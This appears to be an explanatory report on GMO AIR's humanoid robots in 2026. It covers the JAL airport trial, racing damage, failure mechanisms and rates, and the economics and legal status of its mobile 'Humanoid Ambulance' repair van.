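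Some coverage made the trial sound much further along than it was. *Japan Airlines Is Sending Humanoid Robots Onto the Tarmac at Haneda* (Ishara, 2026) describes humanoids going into "live ground handling operations", and the caption to Yan's article describes them as already "helping to run" the airport. Under the companies' timetable, the robots would spend most of the first two years learning separate movements and practising in airport-like conditions.

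At the announcement in a JAL hangar, GMO AIR showed a G1 pushing a container. A loaded container will be difficult for such a small robot to push. The G1 weighs about 343 newtons. If the coefficient of friction between its feet and the floor is 0.6, which is reasonable for rubber on dry concrete, its feet will slip when it pushes with more than about 206 newtons. A 70 kg worker with the same grip could push twice as hard. A 1.5-tonne container weighs about 14,700 newtons, so the robot can keep it moving only if the rolling resistance is below about 1.4 per cent of that weight. Good rollers might meet that limit, but dirty or worn ones might not, and starting the container takes more force than keeping it moving.

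Daily Cargo reports that the partners will compare other models because robots differ in the loads they can handle and the force they can produce. A heavier robot would push better but would be harder to lift into a vehicle when it broke. If the partners keep the G1, it may have to work near its limits, with high loads on its ankle, knee and hip actuators.

Battery life is another limit. GDN Online reports that the trial robots' batteries last two to three hours, so someone would have to change them several times in a working day.

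#### Safety conditions

According to Japan Airlines' *Japan's First Demonstration Experiment for Utilizing Humanoid Robots at Airports Begins* (2026), JAL Ground Service defines the tasks and judges whether the robots meet safety standards, while GMO AIR provides the robots and develops their motions. The partners first study the existing work to find areas where a humanoid can operate safely. They then test the movements repeatedly in conditions that imitate the airport.

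Yoshiteru Suzuki, JAL Ground Service's president, says people will remain responsible for safety management. Jiji Press describes autonomous operation only as a future plan, so people will presumably control or closely supervise the robots at first. The companies have not published a speed limit, a minimum distance from workers or the name of the standard they are using. They have also not explained what a robot must do when it detects a fault. The usual safe response for a fixed machine is to cut the power, but doing so would make a two-legged robot fall over.

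The partners do not appear to have published any results. In its June announcement of the Unitree agreement, GMO AIR said only that the trial had begun. It is unclear whether the robots have learned to work the levers reliably, or how often they have broken down.

#### What a breakdown would interrupt

Jiji Press reports that the trial uses two robots. For now, a breakdown interrupts a test and delays the engineers, but it doesn't delay flights because workers still load the aircraft. GMO AIR can also take the robot back to its lab in Shibuya fairly easily, since it is only about 14 km away.

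A robot breakdown would have greater consequences if the trial succeeded. JAL Ground Service now uses five or six people to load containers onto an aircraft and hopes to halve that number. Today, if one worker twists an ankle, the others can finish the job. If a robot got stuck against a half-moved container, the two or three remaining workers would have to move the robot out of the way and then push the 1.5-tonne containers themselves, which might delay the aircraft.

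JAL Ground Service expects to reach its target by combining humanoids with other measures such as driverless vehicles. JAL has used a driverless tractor to carry cargo containers between two parts of Haneda since 15 December 2025, according to Japan Airlines' slides for a transport ministry committee in August 2026. It plans to extend the service to another cargo route in the 2028 financial year, when the humanoids are due to begin trial operation. If loading eventually needed a tractor and two humanoids, each available 95 per cent of the time and failing independently, all three would be available only about 86 per cent of the time, so JAL would need spare machines or enough people on call to take over.

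Repairing a robot beside an aircraft would also be harder than repairing one in a shop. The area is restricted, so engineers and their vehicle need permission to enter, and they cannot leave a robot in pieces where other vehicles have to pass. It would usually make more sense to swap in a working robot and do the repair elsewhere. The replacement would need the same airport motions and calibration before it could handle containers.

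The published division of duties does not assign this work to anyone. GMO AIR is the obvious candidate, since it supplies the robots. Yan argues that JAL will need to know in advance which faults GMO AIR can fix in Japan, when Unitree's engineers have to step in, and who is responsible during the wait.

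## August 2026: a fall in a race, and how often humanoid robots break

During the airport trial, GMO AIR was also teaching a humanoid to race. The project, GMO Robots, began on 2 April 2026 and was named after the group's athletics team, which had won the New Year Ekiden, a long-distance road relay for company teams, in record time that January. GMO AIR chose these runners' movements as training data because, it argued, ekiden runners can hold a polished form steadily. The engineers' findings might also help the runners improve their form or avoid injuries.

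GMO AIR said running would help prepare robots for paid jobs, since a robot that runs well should be better at carrying loads, climbing stairs and avoiding obstacles. That is reasonable where balance is concerned, but running won't teach a robot to work the levers on a cargo dolly. The company also wanted to win a world athletics competition for humanoids. Its announcement did not name one, but the most likely candidate was the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August.

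### The Games and the ten-minute repair

The Games grew from 280 teams and just over 500 robots in 2025 to 666 teams and 2,056 robots in 2026, according to Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). The rules suited GMO AIR's project. In 2025 many operators ran behind their robots, but in 2026 an operator could give only a single starting command in most athletics events, and the robot then had to run the race by itself, according to 刘 (2026), in *从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛，机器人一天多次刷新人类纪录*.

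GMO AIR entered a G1 in the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres. The robot is 132 cm tall, so it presumably ran in the small group, where a robot just under 1.4 metres tall won the 400 metres in 45.66 seconds. GMO AIR gives the G1's top speed as 2 metres per second, at which 400 metres would take 200 seconds. To have any chance of a medal, the engineers would have had to make it run several times faster, and pushing it that hard would help show which parts break.

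The robot fell in a 400-metre heat and damaged its head. IT之家's *机器人坏了也能叫救护车了* (2026) reports that, according to GMO, engineers at the track fitted spare parts within ten minutes and the G1 then ran in the semi-final.

Neither the organisers nor GMO AIR appears to have published a race result confirming this, so the story depends on what the company told the press. It is consistent with other reporting. China National Radio's *“冰丝带”竞速！人形机器人赛场见证中国硬核科技加速突围* (2026) describes a round between the heats and the final in the large group's 400 metres, so a semi-final in the small group is plausible. The robot can't have done very well afterwards, because 刘 reports that no Unitree robot had won an athletics medal by the end of 23 August, after the 400 and 1,500 metre finals.

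Ten minutes is fast, but the conditions were unusually good. The engineers had seen the robot fall and were already there with the right parts. An engineer who gets a call from a customer across Tokyo has to work out what has gone wrong, pack for the repair and drive there.

IT之家 also doesn't specify which part of the head broke. The G1's depth camera and LiDAR are in its head, so the damage could have been anything from a cracked cover to a dead sensor. A technician can change a cover with a screwdriver. A new sensor needs plugging in and probably a calibration check, which a practised team might still finish in ten minutes. Replacing a hip actuator would almost certainly take longer, so the repair at the Games is weak evidence of how quickly GMO AIR could repair a robot that can't stand.

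### Two accounts of where the idea came from

GMO AIR told this story to explain the Humanoid Ambulance. According to IT之家, the repair in Beijing inspired the vehicle. PCWPlus, drawing on Euronews, instead traces the idea to earlier robots that broke down at work and had to be sent away for repair, which disrupted their work. Tomohiro Uchida, GMO AIR's president, said the company had learned from this that it needed to provide replacement humanoids.

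Both accounts can be true, since they explain different parts of the service. The race is a reason to bring engineers and spare parts to the robot, and the earlier breakdowns are a reason to bring a second robot. Nobody needed a second robot in Beijing because the first one was running again in time.

However, the whole idea is unlikely to have come from the race, because GMO AIR unveiled the van on 8 September, little more than two weeks after the 400-metre heats. In that time it would have had to think of the service, find a vehicle, get an outside designer to plan the interior and exterior, and fit out the van. GMO AIR had probably started on the van before the Games, and the repair then gave it a good story for the launch.

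The earlier breakdowns therefore matter more, but the company has said very little about them. PCWPlus doesn't report how many there were, which customers were affected, how long repairs took or where the robots were sent. A van would save some time if a repair took two days at GMO AIR's own lab in Shibuya, but far more if the robot had to go back to its maker in China, which could take weeks.

### Takizawa's figures

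Shota Takizawa, whom IT之家 describes as a senior research engineer at GMO AIR, said that a humanoid has roughly a 30 to 40 per cent chance of damage to its parts after three months of use. He also said that nearly all the humanoids failed in the company's tests of high-intensity movements.

Takizawa did not say how many robots these figures came from, so it is hard to know how reliable they are. The group's lab had 10 humanoids when it opened in April, and GMO AIR also had robots with customers. If three out of ten robots had been damaged, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 7 to 65 per cent. With 35 damaged out of 100, it would narrow to between 26 and 45 per cent.

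Takizawa also did not say which models the figures cover. GMO AIR works with several, and if the figures combine them, one model could break more often than the others without the figures showing it.

The definition of damage may matter most. A scratched shell, a finger that no longer closes and a dead hip actuator could all count as part damage, but only the last would certainly stop the robot from working. IT之家 also uses a different word for the high-intensity tests, saying the robots "failed" or malfunctioned. That could include a crashed program or a motor that shut down until it cooled. The two figures may therefore count different things, so readers can't assume they are the low and high ends of one scale.

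#### What 35 per cent in three months would mean

Suppose the middle of Takizawa's range, 35 per cent, is right, and that a robot runs the same risk of damage every month however old it is. If damage occurs λ times a month on average, the chance that a robot gets through *t* months without any is e^(−λt). For three months this has to equal 0.65, so:

λ = −ln(0.65) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.14 damage events per robot a month

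The average time to the first damage is 1 ÷ λ, or about seven months. If ten robots suffer damage independently, the chance that all of them get through a quarter undamaged is 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3 per cent, so the chance that at least one is damaged is 98.7 per cent.

| Chance of damage in three months | Damage events per robot a month | Average time to first damage | Chance of damage to at least one of ten robots in a quarter |
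|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 months | 97.2% |
| 35% | 0.14 | 7.0 months | 98.7% |
| 40% | 0.17 | 5.9 months | 99.4% |

A company with ten humanoids should therefore expect damage every quarter, wherever in the range the true figure lies. If a robot ran for an average of seven months between cases of damage, and each case stopped it for three weeks, it would be available about 91 per cent of the time. A one-day repair would raise that to 99.5 per cent. This is the best case for a repair van, because some damage presumably doesn't stop the robot at all.

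The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of a constant failure rate, but the rate often changes as real machines age. Some machines leave the factory with faults, such as a loose screw or a badly soldered joint, which show up in the first weeks. The machines that survive this period then break less often. Others run well at first and break more often as gears, bearings and cables wear out.

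The same 35 per cent gives very different forecasts in these two cases. If wear makes the risk rise in proportion to a robot's age, the average time to the first damage is about four months, and a robot that gets through its first quarter undamaged has a 72 per cent chance of damage in the next. If early faults dominate and the risk falls in inverse proportion to the square root of age, the average is about 32 months and the chance of damage in that second quarter is 16 per cent. If GMO AIR published the age of each robot when it broke, readers could tell which case applies. The fleet is young, so the company may not know yet either.

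Months are also a poor measure of use. If the robots behind Takizawa's figure walked for two hours a day on 20 days a month, they ran for 120 hours in three months and suffered damage about once every 280 hours. A robot on eight-hour shifts would reach 280 hours in 35 working days. If GMO AIR's robots had been racing and doing somersaults, though, a robot that stands in a showroom and talks to visitors might last far longer than seven months.

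The assumption that robots break independently of one another is also weaker than it looks. Ten identical robots that receive the same faulty update, or perform the same jump at the same event, may all break in the same week.

#### How the races compare

The Games provide a rough check on Takizawa's second claim, about high-intensity use. Jimu News' *机器人运动会上演花式摔倒* (2026) covered the eight heats of the large group's 400 metres on 22 August. Four robots ran in the first three heats, and three fell. One threw off sparks, one fell before the first bend and left with the staff, and the third tore the track. In the last heat another robot fell, got up and crossed the line, then hit equipment beside the track and broke apart.

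The better robots were much steadier. All four in the next day's final finished, with times between 38.15 and 40.08 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). Their teams had far more experience than some others at the Games. China National Radio spoke to two first-year students whose robot, developed in a month, did not finish its 400 metres.

Hard running makes humanoids fall and sometimes breaks them. But these robots were larger, some of them ran at 10 metres per second, and Jimu News counted falls and wrecks without recording which parts failed. Its counts make Takizawa's "nearly all" believable for extreme tests, but they can't confirm the 30 to 40 per cent. That would require a record of ordinary robots doing ordinary jobs for three months.

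### What breaks, and why

#### Impacts

A fall is the most obvious way to damage a humanoid. If the robot topples stiffly, like a pole pivoting at its foot, its head moves faster than any other part. In such a fall, the head of a robot 1.32 metres tall hits the floor at about 6.2 metres per second, as fast as an object dropped from two metres.

The damage depends largely on the distance over which the head stops. If a hard shell gives way by 5 millimetres, the average deceleration is about 400 times gravity. With 5 centimetres of soft padding, it is about 40 times gravity, which a camera or circuit board is much more likely to survive. A robot can also reduce the impact by bending its knees or putting out an arm as it falls.

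Engineers have tried to build this protection into the body. *肩部に備えた車輪で転倒時の衝撃緩和を図る車輪移動変形型ヒューマノイド*, a 2025 Japanese conference paper from the University of Electro-Communications, describes a humanoid with unpowered wheels on its shoulders and powered wheels on its legs. Urethane tape around the shoulder wheels cushions the impact. The fall puts the robot on its wheels, so it can roll to level ground before standing up. The design also keeps anything the robot is holding from touching the floor.

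According to the paper's summary, the robot absorbed shocks effectively and recovered from falls on uneven ground. The summary gives no figure for the reduction in force and no damage rate to compare with Takizawa's. An experiment on falls would measure the chance of damage per fall, so GMO AIR would have to say how often its robots fall before the two rates could be compared.

Running makes an impact far worse. A robot that topples from standing releases roughly 6 joules of energy per kilogram, while one running at 10 metres per second carries 50. Open's *Robot Olympics, Human Problems* describes a robot that hit a safety barrier while training for the Games and appeared to fold in half. Two sprinters that beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record ran into a padded wall at the end of their runs, and Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* said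 that they "likely couldn't survive in the real world". That may be true of sprinters, but robots in jobs such as reception will rarely need to run that fast.

Many falls do no visible harm. China National Radio reports that most robots at this year's Games could stand up again without help, usually within three seconds, whereas in 2025 people had to pick them up. In *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), Guo Yijie, who leads development of the winning Tiangong robots, says that falling is normal in competition and that the team trains its robots to get up quickly. A robot that can get up by itself saves the customer from calling for help after every fall, but it could also keep working with a cracked bracket until the bracket breaks.

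#### Gears

An impact at the foot or hand travels back through the limb into the gears. When the floor suddenly stops the limb, the spinning part of the motor has to stop too. If the motor turns 20 times for each turn of the joint, the gearing multiplies that part's resistance to stopping by 20 squared, or 400. The gear teeth take that load and can chip or strip even if the motor is unharmed.

The motor's torque limit gives no protection here, because it limits only the torque the motor can produce. If a 35 kg robot lands from a stumble with one and a half times its weight on one foot, and its knee is 30 cm from the line of that force, the load on the knee is about 154 newton-metres, which is more than the 120 newton-metre maximum Unitree gives for the stronger EDU knee.

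Smaller loads wear the teeth gradually. Worn gears have some play, so the foot lands slightly away from its calculated position. The robot then stumbles more often, and each stumble adds another shock. This is one way the damage rate could rise with age.

The racing teams treated the joints as a weak point. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the Beijing centre that makes the Tiangong robots, told China National Radio that the team had made its larger robot lighter and strengthened its hips and frame so that it could run faster. Its speed rose from 7 to 10 metres per second in a month, which doubles the energy in a crash.

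#### Heat

A motor needs more current to produce more torque, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. Even a robot standing still with bent knees heats its motors the whole time. Copper's resistance also rises as it warms, so a winding at 100°C gives off about 30 per cent more heat than one at 20°C for the same torque.

If the temperature keeps rising, the insulation around the wires can break down and the magnets can permanently lose strength. A robot's software normally prevents this damage by reducing the power or switching the motor off, but the robot will then probably fall.

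Heat also affects movement well before anything shuts down. Han told 刘 that a robot may take a bend perfectly on its first lap but be less stable after three or four laps because its joints are hot. Several robots failed to finish the 1,500 metres, though 刘 doesn't report how many had overheated.

A G1 did overheat on a longer course that autumn. Phoenix Technology's *宇树机器人因过热退出登泰山大赛，被担架抬下山* (2026) reports on a 3.9 km race up Mount Tai in eastern China on 2 November, with more than 3,100 steps. Partway up, the operator withdrew the G1 for safety, and staff carried it down on a stretcher. Climbing is hard on the knees and hips, which have to lift the whole robot at every step. The G1 may have worked normally once it cooled, and it isn't clear whether Takizawa would have counted a breakdown with no damaged parts.

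#### Cables, connectors and circuit boards

Cable failures are harder to notice. At one full stride a second, a hip bends 3,600 times an hour, or 432,000 times in the 120 hours of walking assumed above. The repeated bending snaps the copper strands inside the cable one by one. The broken ends of the last few may still touch when the leg is straight and separate when it bends, so the fault is intermittent and the robot can pass a test while standing still.

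Connectors have a similar problem. Vibration rubs the metal contacts against each other, which wears off their coating, and it can work a plug loose. Losing contact for a few hundredths of a second is enough to make the computer miss several readings from a joint. If that happens while the robot has one foot in the air, it may fall and break another part, such as a camera. The engineer who arrives will then see the broken camera before finding the loose plug that caused the fall.

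Hard movement also strains the electronics. Guo said in Beijing News' *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026) that manufacturers now need more reliable control and power boards because competing robots draw so much power. Sprinting requires a sudden, large current. If the battery or power board can't supply it, the voltage drops and the computer may restart mid-step.

#### Hands

Hands combine most of these problems. Their motors, gears and cables have to be thin enough to fit in or near the fingers, so they can't take much force. Hands also touch things all day, and they may have to bear the robot's weight when it breaks a fall or pushes itself up. A robot with a broken finger can still walk and greet visitors, but it can't do a job that requires gripping a lever.

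Hands also add a lot of joints. A fully equipped G1 EDU has up to 43, including 14 in its hands. If Takizawa's 35 per cent applied to the standard 23-joint G1, and all the damage came equally from its joints, each joint would last more than 13 years on average. A robot with 43 joints of the same quality would have a 55 per cent chance of damage in three months. The choice of robot alone could therefore change the figure by 20 percentage points, apart from any effect of how hard GMO AIR's robots had been working.

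## September 2026: the vehicle, its equipment and how a call-out works

GMO AIR announced the Humanoid Ambulance on 8 September 2026 and presented it at a press event. According to PCWPlus, Shota Takizawa, the engineer who gave the damage figures, argued there that society would need such a service once humanoids became more common. The company showed one van. Darth Sahara, IT之家 and PCWPlus all explain how a call-out is meant to work, but none describes a real one, so there are no arrival or repair times by which to judge the service.

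### The van and its equipment

The three reports largely agree on what the van carries. IT之家 gives the most detail about the small items and is the only one to mention a stretcher.

| Equipment | Reported by | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic equipment | Darth Sahara, PCWPlus | Measuring voltages and checking signals from the joints |
| Computers | IT之家 | Reading logs, restoring software, resetting zero points |
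| Spare parts | All three | Replacing broken components |
| Consumables | IT之家 | Probably grease, screws, tape and cable ties |
| Repair tools | Darth Sahara, PCWPlus | Opening covers and joints |
| Stretcher made for humanoids | IT之家 | Moving a robot that cannot walk |
| Replacement robot | All three | Taking over the customer's work |

None of the three names the make or model of the van.

The stretcher is probably useful. Two people can easily lift a G1, but its motors stop holding the joints when the power is off, so its arms and legs swing about. A limb with a cracked bracket or a half-torn cable may then suffer more damage on the way to the van. A stretcher supports the whole body and lets the engineers strap down the damaged part. It would help even more with UBTECH's adult-sized Walker E.

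Before loading any robot, the engineers should also take out and inspect its battery, because a crushed or dented lithium battery can catch fire hours later. The published equipment lists don't mention a fireproof box for damaged batteries.

They don't mention a lifting frame either. Developers often hang a humanoid from a frame while they test its legs, so that it can't fall. Without one, the engineers would have to hold the robot up themselves or skip a full walking test at the customer's site. That might be acceptable after changing a camera, but risky after changing a hip or knee.

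#### Choosing the spare parts

Darth Sahara says the van carries the main spare parts, and IT之家 reports that they are for various robots, but neither lists them. The van can hardly carry every part for all three makes of humanoid that GMO AIR has offered.

Suppose the engineers can identify 90 per cent of hardware faults at the customer's premises, have the right part for 80 per cent of those, and can do 70 per cent of those repairs outside a workshop. They would then repair about 50 per cent of the broken robots on site (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). These percentages are guesses, but even if each step usually succeeds, many robots will still have to go back to the lab.

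GMO AIR can improve its chances of repairing a robot on site by diagnosing as much as possible before the van leaves. PCWPlus reports that the van is at GMO's Tokyo headquarters, where the group also has its Humanoid Lab. The engineers can therefore pack parts for the particular fault and bring a replacement robot of the right model, instead of carrying a fixed stock.

Sources differ slightly on how many replacement robots the van carries. The summary of Euronews' *Una empresa japonesa presenta una ambulancia robótica para reparar humanoides in situ* (2026) mentions replacement humanoids in the plural, while Darth Sahara and PCWPlus describe one on board. One is more likely, given everything else the van has to hold, and the plural may refer to the service in general.

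#### An ambulance by design

Yasumichi Morita of the Tokyo design firm GLAMOROUS, best known for restaurant and shop interiors, designed the van inside and out. PCWPlus reports that Morita took ideas from emergency vehicles around the world and that the van has eye-catching paintwork and purple light bars on the roof. Ghoshal compares its appearance to that of a conventional ambulance.

A plain white van with the same tools and engineers would do the job just as well, so GMO AIR presumably hired a well-known designer partly for publicity. The interior could make a practical difference if Morita planned it around the work, for example by placing the stretcher so that two people can slide it out without first unloading the replacement robot. PCWPlus does not describe the layout.

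### From a fault to a working robot

A call-out begins when one of GMO AIR's humanoids breaks down. The customer presumably contacts GMO AIR as it would about any other problem with the rental. Ghoshal's headline refers to 9-1-1, and Назаров's *Телефон 112 для робота* uses the European emergency number, but neither number is connected to the van. Japan's ambulance number, 119, is for human patients.

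GMO AIR then decides whether to send the van. Darth Sahara reports that the decision depends on the robot's condition, and PCWPlus reports that the company decides case by case, but neither describes the criteria. It would make sense to keep the van for faults that the engineers can't fix remotely.

At the site, an engineer examines the robot and tries to repair it. If that fails, the replacement robot takes over and the broken one goes to Shibuya. According to PCWPlus, the engineers use the replacement if they can't get the robot working, but Darth Sahara says they use it if they can't repair the robot quickly. The second rule is better for the customer, who would otherwise have no working robot during a long repair.

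The order of the steps also affects how long the customer waits. Suppose a repair attempt takes two hours and works 60 per cent of the time, and setting up the replacement takes 45 minutes. If the engineers try the repair first, the customer waits an average of 2.3 hours (2 + 0.4 × 0.75) after they arrive, compared with 45 minutes every time if they set up the replacement first.

GMO AIR still has good reasons to try the repair first. A successful repair keeps the replacement robot free for the next customer and avoids a later trip to exchange the robots again. If two engineers came, one could set up the replacement while the other worked on the broken robot. PCWPlus mentions engineers in the plural, so this may be possible, but it doesn't say how many travel.

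#### Making the replacement useful

Before a replacement robot can do the broken robot's job, the engineers have to install the customer's program, connect the robot to the local network and check that its software versions match. If it moves around the building, it also needs the map the broken robot used. GMO AIR could keep copies of the software, network settings and map in Shibuya and load them before the van leaves.

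The engineers need to copy the old robot's work program to the replacement but keep the replacement's own zero points and camera calibration, which are specific to its body. A quick test is enough for a robot that waves at visitors, but one that picks up objects would need a test with the actual objects in their actual places.

#### What happens in Shibuya

IT之家 reports that the lab will further diagnose robots that the engineers can't repair on site, and PCWPlus calls it a repair centre. The group's description of the lab in April didn't mention this work. Darth Sahara says more broadly that a broken robot goes to a suitable place for repair, such as the Shibuya lab. Under that wording, GMO AIR could send robots with difficult faults elsewhere, perhaps to the manufacturer.

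If the repaired robot was a rental, GMO AIR may not need to return it to the same customer. It can leave the replacement there and put the repaired robot on the next van. A customer who owns its robot will probably want the same one back, which means another trip.

### An illustration: a knee that stops responding

Suppose a G1 is greeting visitors in a showroom 10 km from Shibuya. At 10:00, its right knee stops responding and it falls over. The times in this example are invented.

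The staff keep visitors away, switch the robot off and call GMO AIR. An engineer asks them to leave it on the floor, turn it on again and stand back. The robot connects to the network, and 22 of its 23 joints respond. So the battery and main computer are working, but restarting the robot has not fixed the fault.

The engineer next checks the right ankle. In many robots the joints of a leg share one data cable, which runs from the hip through the knee to the ankle. If this robot is wired that way and the ankle still responds, the cable is probably intact. According to the log, the knee was not hot before the fault, so a burnt-out motor is less likely. A loose plug at the knee or a failed circuit board inside the actuator would fit the evidence better.

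Both need a visit. The team packs a knee actuator and a spare cable, loads the showroom's program onto another G1, and leaves at 10:45. At an average of 20 km/h the drive takes 30 minutes, and the engineers need another ten to park and bring in their equipment. They reach the robot at 11:25.

They remove the battery, check for cracks and open the knee cover. If the plug is loose, they can push it back in, secure it, and test the robot within perhaps half an hour. In this case the plug is firm. They strap the leg down, turn the power back on and measure the correct voltage at the joint, but they get no response, even through the spare cable. By 12:00 they are fairly sure that the actuator's own electronics have failed.

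To replace the actuator, the engineers would have to take off the lower leg, fit the new unit, store a new zero point and test the robot's balance. They expect this to take two hours if the fall has not damaged anything else. They use the replacement robot instead, and by 12:45 it is greeting visitors.

The showroom has been without a robot for 2 hours and 45 minutes. Repairing the knee on site would have left it without one until 14:00, or four hours in total, and sending the robot to its manufacturer might have taken three weeks. Most of the time saved compared with sending it away comes from having people and equipment nearby. The replacement robot saves a further hour and a quarter, and would save far more if the team had not brought the right actuator.

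Back in Shibuya, the engineers can fit the new knee, test it against a working G1, and inspect the head and hands for damage from the fall. If they have no spare actuator, the repair has to wait for one from Unitree. GMO AIR has one less robot to use until then, but the showroom still has one.

### Which robots, where and how soon

Only GMO AIR's customers can use the service. According to Darth Sahara, it is neither a city emergency service nor a repair scheme open to the public. Someone who bought a G1 from another dealer cannot call the van, even if GMO AIR's engineers know how to repair it.

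It is less clear whether the service covers robots that customers bought from GMO AIR. Darth Sahara limits it to GMO's own robots, which would seem to exclude sold ones, but later refers more broadly to robots in GMO AIR's portfolio. PCWPlus describes robots that GMO AIR has deployed, which could include a robot it sold and installed. GMO AIR began selling Unitree robots with maintenance in June, so it has an obvious reason to include sold robots. Rented robots are almost certainly covered, and the two in the Haneda trial presumably are too.

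GMO has only one van, which also limits the service. *Японська компанія представила автомобіль «швидкої допомоги» для роботів-гуманоїдів* (Валерія Гуржий, 2026) reports that GMO plans to add vehicles if demand grows. Until then, the van needs at least six hours to reach a robot in Osaka, roughly 500 km away by road. An engineer from GMO AIR could get there by train in less than half that time, but probably without a replacement robot.

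If two robots in Tokyo fail on the same morning, the second customer may not have to wait for the van to return, because a folded G1 would fit in an ordinary estate car with a toolbox and a few spare parts. GMO AIR is more likely to be short of engineers or replacement robots, which are harder to hire at short notice than a car.

A replacement robot stays with the customer until the repair is finished. Suppose GMO AIR needs to lend one out twice a month on average, for three weeks each time. An average of about 1.4 replacements would then be in use, so a single one would often be unavailable. If the breakdowns came at random, the company would need four to have one free about 95 per cent of the time. If repairs took three days instead, the average in use would fall to 0.2, and a single replacement would be free about 82 per cent of the time.

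#### The fifteen-minute claim

GMO AIR has not promised a fixed response time, according to Darth Sahara. The fifteen-minute figure comes from a hypothetical example Назаров uses to explain the idea. One of a small hotel's cleaning robots breaks down at the start of the working day, an employee calls the robot ambulance, and the problem is solved fifteen minutes later.

That promise would also be very hard to keep. At 20 km/h, the van covers 5 km in fifteen minutes, about a third of the way from Shibuya to Haneda. If the repair took ten minutes, as at the Beijing race, the engineers would have five minutes for the phone call, the packing and the drive.

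JD.com, by contrast, advertises that an engineer will arrive within two hours in Beijing. GMO AIR has no comparable public figure, though it may agree one privately in a rental contract. The reports by Darth Sahara, IT之家 and PCWPlus also don't give the price of a visit or the service's opening hours, which would matter much more to an airport that runs all night than to a showroom that closes at six.

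### Is it legally an ambulance?

Japan's Road Traffic Act gives emergency vehicle status to fire engines, ambulances and other types of vehicle listed in a cabinet order, but only while they are driving on urgent business. A vehicle does not qualify just by looking like one of these. The list includes vehicles that electricity and gas companies use for urgent work to prevent danger. Many operators also have to apply to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police.

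The driver of an emergency vehicle must normally sound a siren and show a red warning light. The driver may then go through a red light after slowing down and checking for other traffic, and may cross to the right-hand side of the road when necessary. Other drivers have to make way.

GMO AIR's van is almost certainly not an emergency vehicle under the law. Legally, ambulances are for sick and injured people, and repairing a rented robot is not urgent work by a public utility. The van's purple light bars also suggest that it lacks this status, since an emergency vehicle needs a red light. Japanese rules let a driver who has to stop on an expressway put out a flashing purple light instead of a warning triangle, but they bar most additional flashing lights on ordinary vehicles, so the van's light bars probably shine steadily or stay off in traffic.

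The van therefore has to wait at red lights and obey the same speed limits as any delivery vehicle. If emergency status raised its average speed from 20 to 30 km/h, the 10 km drive to the showroom would take 20 minutes instead of 30, saving only ten minutes in a call-out of nearly three hours.

Parking may be more difficult. Many car parks in Tokyo have a height limit of about 2.1 metres, and a van with light bars on its roof could easily be taller. The engineers might then have to park in the street or at a loading bay and take the replacement robot through the building on the stretcher.

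## September to December 2026: reception, demand and whether the service can pay

GMO AIR planned to have the van in service by the end of September 2026. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention any call-outs, a second van or a customer who chose GMO AIR because of the service. The van may still have been busy, since a rental company has little reason to announce that its robots break down. But without a record of visits, any answer to whether the service can pay for itself is an estimate.

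### The first three months

The press mostly treated the van as a clever or amusing idea. Ghoshal wrote that GMO was "thinking one step ahead", since humanoids are not yet common in homes and factories. Riccio took it more seriously as a business, arguing that humanoid rental companies are really selling working time, and that a customer whose robot waits three weeks for a courier will not renew the contract.

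Riccio was also uneasy about the comparison with human ambulances, which Riccio says take about 45 minutes in Japan to get a patient to hospital after a call. The article ends with the question of which vehicle should go first if the two meet at a junction. Under Japanese law, GMO AIR's van would almost certainly have to give way.

GMO AIR also continued other humanoid projects. On 20 October it and the clothing chain United Arrows began taking advance orders for clothes for humanoids. GMO AIR is also running a contest in which robot hands use tweezers or chopsticks to move roasted beans one at a time from one plate to another. GMOインターネットグループ (2026) named the judges on 20 November and set the final for 26 March 2027.

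Contest entrants can use the robots and hands at GMO's Humanoid Lab, so some of the robots that could temporarily replace a customer's broken one may be in use in early 2027. One of the judges, a manufacturing YouTuber known as Monozukuri Taro, cites forecasts that hands will account for up to 30 per cent of a humanoid's total cost. If those forecasts are right, hands could be among the most expensive spare parts in the van.

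The closest known rival is still JD.com, whose robot ambulances had reached Europe but not Japan by June.

### How many robots a van needs

Takizawa's damage figures work out at about 0.14 damage events per robot a month. If every event led to a visit, 10 robots would need about 1.4 call-outs a month, 100 robots about 14, and 1,000 robots about 140. The real number could be lower, because minor damage such as a scratched shell doesn't need a visit, or higher, because a loose plug or lost calibration may need one even though no part is damaged.

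GMO AIR has not published the van's running costs, so this estimate assumes 3 million yen a year for the lease, parking, insurance and equipment, and 8 million yen a year for each of its two engineers. If the engineers do no other work, the service costs 19 million yen a year before parts and replacement robots. The estimate also assumes that one team can handle two call-outs a day, 250 days a year.

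| Robots at customers' sites | Call-outs a month | Vans needed | Cost per call-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1 | 1,130,000 yen |
| 100 | 14 | 1 | 113,000 yen |
| 1,000 | 140 | 4 | 45,000 yen |

With ten robots, each visit would cost about half as much as a new standard G1. GMO AIR can avoid most of that cost by using engineers who spend the rest of their time developing software and motions. If a call-out takes two engineers half a day each, their time costs about 32,000 yen, and the total per visit falls to roughly 210,000 yen. That is still about two days' rental at the advertised starting price of 100,000 yen a day.

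The van is needed only for robots outside the lab, and it is unclear how many robots customers have. Jiji Press reported that GMO hoped to have 100 humanoids in Shibuya, but engineers can repair those without driving anywhere.

### What the replacement robot adds

A comparison of availability shows that on-site repairs and a replacement robot bring very different savings. The comparison assumes that a robot works for 210 days on average between failures and that a repair at the manufacturer keeps it away for 21 days. The shorter times in the table are also assumptions. Riccio's three-week wait for a courier is an illustration too, and GMO AIR has not published its repair times.

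| Arrangement | Average time without a working robot | Availability of a working robot | Days lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes away for repair, no replacement | 21 days | 90.9% | 33.2 |
| Van repairs half the robots within a day, the rest go away for 21 days, no replacement | 11 days | 95.0% | 18.2 |
| Courier brings a replacement | 2 days | 99.1% | 3.4 |
| Van brings a replacement | 1 day | 99.5% | 1.7 |
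| Customer keeps a spare on site | 1 hour | 99.98% | 0.1 |

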